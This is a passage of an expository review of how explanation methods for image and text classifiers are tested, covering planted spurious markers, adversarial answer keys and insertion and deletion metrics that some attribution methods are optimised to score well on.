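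When the original labels are only partly spoiled, the correct importance of each feature is known only as a range. If r is 0.8 and the network is always right, the bird alone can raise accuracy from 50% to at most 80%, and it adds nothing once the watermark is visible. Averaged over the two orders, as in SHAP, the bird contributes at most 15 points of the 50-point gain and the watermark at least 35, so the watermark should get at least 70% of the importance. The share SHAP gave the watermark fell as r rose, as it should, but this did not happen with the other alterations.

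Zhou and colleagues also tested attention, using beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have used the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, possibly because the network computes attention after mixing information between neighbouring words. It can then detect "the" at the position of the next word, and a reader could mistake a highlight there for evidence that the next word matters.

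### A hospital tag that nobody has mentioned

People often use explanations to look for flaws they don't yet know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this use with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

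To check each network, they added the marker to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the label changed to the marker's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every marker and class.

The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled a map that flags only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

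| Method | X-rays of hands, spurious network | X-rays of hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps seem to highlight the tag almost as strongly when the network ignores it as when the network uses it. The plain gradient even scored higher for the normal network. Anyone who saw only the map for the network that uses the tag would think the method had worked. The similarity measure probably exaggerates the problem, because two mostly dark maps resemble each other whatever they highlight. But the comparison with a normal network is essential, because testing only networks that use the marker can't reveal false alarms.

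An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it, and a faithful explanation of those images cannot flag a tag that isn't there. For three of the methods, the two networks' maps of tag-free hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. But that would hardly help the engineer, who usually has only one network and wouldn't know which differences matter. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective even when the flaw is unknown.

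Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These ratings measure how useful an explanation is to people rather than how faithful it is to the network. Among people not warned about possible flaws, the spurious network got a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without any explanation. A warning did not lower the SmoothGrad rating. The maps made people slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the network.

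### Adversarial changes as an answer key

Researchers can also test explanations without planting a feature before training. They change a trained classifier's input until the predicted label changes, then check whether an explanation identifies the change. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) did this for sound and images in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*. They were testing faithfulness, although the title uses the word "plausibility".

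They first attacked a network that detects singing in short excerpts of music. They ran LIME on each altered excerpt, then added to the clean version only the part of the attack that lay in LIME's top three of 20 segments. This reproduced the changed label in 32% of the excerpts that originally had singing and 41% of those that did not. Choosing the segments that the attack changed most worked better for almost any number of segments.

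A stricter test used excerpts where changing a single segment was enough to change the label. LIME ranked that segment first less than half the time. A random guess would be right 5% of the time, so LIME did find some of the changes, but the test included only 52 excerpts.

The tests on photographs covered 13 methods and five ImageNet networks. LIME did best when the segments followed the contours of the image. Adding the attack in its top three segments changed the label in 37.8% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the network. With 16 equal squares instead, the rate of label changes for ResNet-50 fell from 44.7% to 17.5%. Part of that drop arose because each image had only about 11 contour segments, so three of them covered more of the image than three of the 16 squares.

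Hoedt and colleagues conclude that explanations struggle to find the relevant parts of an input. But the region an attack changes is not always the most relevant, because the change can work together with features the attack never touched. Suppose a classifier answers "singing" when the evidence from four segments adds up to more than 4. The segments of a clean excerpt contribute 3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, for a total of 3.7. An attack raises the last contribution to 1, which brings the total to 4.7 and changes the answer to "singing".

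Blanking the first segment would now lower the total to 1.7, while blanking the changed one would lower it only to 3.7. An explanation that flags the first segment therefore describes the classifier correctly, even though it is wrong according to the answer key. The changed segment explains why the label differs from that of the clean excerpt. The key would be a fair test if the explanation replaced segments with their clean versions instead of blanking them. Restoring the first segment would then make no difference, and restoring the changed one would reverse the label. Planted markers with random labels mostly avoid this problem, because the rest of the input doesn't help the network predict the label.

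### Running the correct answer through the tests

Models whose important features are known can also be used to check the tests themselves. Zheng and colleagues did this and found that a standard removal score sometimes ranked random explanations above correct ones. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic data and models, and evaluates explanations both against the known important features and with insertion and deletion tests.

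In the film-review experiment, a correct explanation of a two-word rule flags both planted words. If a removal test deletes them, the model is left with an ordinary review and should label it by its sentiment. The planted label was random, so it matches the sentiment in about half the reviews, and in those reviews the model's label will usually stay the same. A correct explanation should therefore fail the removal test about half the time.

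Bastings and colleagues also made test sets in which the planted words always contradict the original label. On these sets, a correct explanation should pass for roughly nine in ten short reviews, because BERT classifies about that many correctly by sentiment. But an explanation that flags only one of the two planted words should pass just as often, since neither word determines the label without the other. A test that keeps only the flagged words should distinguish the two explanations, although a model may respond oddly to two made-up words surrounded by blanks.

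*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies the same idea inside language models. It uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by a known edit and tests whether explanations identify the internal features that the edit affected. The score is the chance that a method ranks an affected feature above an unaffected one. SHAP computed on single texts scored 0.520 when the edit removed something, close to the 0.5 expected from random ranking, and 0.792 when it inserted something. The reference answers were also imperfect, because the measured response had the expected sign for only 77% of removals and 70% of insertions.

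### Explanations built to score well

The usual insertion and deletion tests are keep-only and removal tests repeated at many cut-offs. An insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in order of importance. A deletion test starts from the full image and blanks pixels in the same order. The score is the model's average confidence across the cut-offs, which should be high for insertion and low for deletion.

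In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) designed SHAPE, a method unrelated to SHAP, to fool these tests. It hides random parts of an image 6,000 times and gives each pixel the model's average loss of confidence when that pixel is hidden. For ResNet-101, SHAPE scored 0.844 on insertion and 0.088 on deletion, compared with 0.687 and 0.174 for Grad-CAM. It also beat RISE, a standard method that gives each pixel the average confidence when that pixel is visible, although RISE did slightly better on VGG16. People could make little sense of most SHAPE maps, and the researchers concluded that the tests are unreliable.

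That conclusion does not follow, because an unreadable map may be faithful. SHAPE is also much closer to RISE than it looks. Let p be the chance that a pixel is visible, a the average confidence when it is visible, and b the average when it is hidden. The average over all the masks is

m = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Because m is the same for every pixel, a pixel with a higher a must have a lower b. RISE ranks pixels by a, while SHAPE ranks them by how far b falls below the confidence for the full image. The two rankings are identical if both methods use the same masks and hiding parts of the image lowers confidence. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a bad explanation can get a good score.

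Zhang and McMillan (2025) give stronger evidence in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. Their method, EQO, adjusts each image's map to raise the map's insertion score. To test whether the score depends on the network's usual calculation, they find the internal channels that most support the label of the full image, switch them off, and repeat the insertion test. The last column shows how much of the score remains.

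| Method, on ResNet-50 | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of insertion score that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% |

EQO has by far the best insertion score, but it keeps most of that score without the channels that supported the original label. In another test, EQO started from completely black images and got ResNet-50 to give a requested label 97.1% of the time. Those images contained nothing to explain, so the mask's pattern must have produced the label. The same weakness let Chefer and colleagues find "shovel" in photographs without one.

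ClipGrad blocks adjustments that move the network's internal activity further from its activity on the full image. It cut the success rate on black images to 0.1% and removed most of EQO's lead on insertion. The check on internal channels is less conclusive for vision transformers, where two ordinary methods scored about the same as EQO. Zhang and McMillan also acknowledge that switching channels off can itself create unnatural activity.

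Requiring good results on both tests would rule out EQO, which has a poor deletion score, but not a method that optimises both. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) deliberately optimise both in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, reasoning that a method should aim for these scores if they measure something desirable. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network on 10,000 images to predict a ranking of the pixels. On four ImageNet networks, its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It takes 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE takes almost 13.

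Møller and colleagues prove that the best possible ranking gives the best set of pixels of every size, provided that each best set contains the next smaller one. This condition can fail when features interact. In the review "fine, not bad", the best single word may be "fine" and the best pair "not bad", so no ranking gives both. They accept that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but point out that any method that shows a single map relies on a similar assumption.

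In defence of Ra-NEM, they also report that its maps change when they randomise the explained network's parameters. This shows that the maps depend on the network, but not that they flag the right pixels. In another removal test, blanking 16.8% of an image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change ResNet-50's label, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but the fill was one used in Ra-NEM's training. Ra-NEM may still be harder to game than EQO, because it must predict a ranking for each new image without trying masks on it. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which also trains on insertion and deletion, adds ROAD and a comparison with object outlines to show that its results are not artefacts of the training objective. But ROAD is also a removal test, and agreement with outlines shows only that the maps are plausible.

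Insertion and deletion scores are therefore a poor way to rank methods when only some of the methods were trained on those scores. A planted marker would be a better final test, as long as the developers had not tuned their method on similar markers.

### Simple markers and natural features

An obvious objection to all the planted-feature studies is that real classifiers rely on subtler features than "#0". *AttributionLab* concedes that its settings "may appear primitive" but defends them as a controlled laboratory for testing methods before people use them. This is a good argument for taking failures seriously, because there is little reason to trust a method with a vague combination of words if it misses a word that determines the label by itself.

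A perfect score on a simple marker is weak evidence that a method will find natural features. In the LSTM, gradient times input found every planted word in long film reviews, but its score fell to 0.35 under one extra condition, that the word counted only in context. Natural clues are also rarely decisive. The photographer's tag, for example, was missing from most of the horse pictures.

Planted features can also make a method look worse than it would on natural ones. A blurred background has no clear outline for a heat map to trace, so a method that does badly on it may still be good at locating objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest using image generators and language models to plant more realistic features, which would reduce this difference while keeping the important features known.

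In the meantime, Bastings and colleagues recommend that before explaining a real model, developers train a similar one that has to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. The film review results show why the models need to be similar. They recommend the length of the gradient for finding simple word combinations in BERT, but in the LSTM the same method found only about half of the words in the planted pairs.
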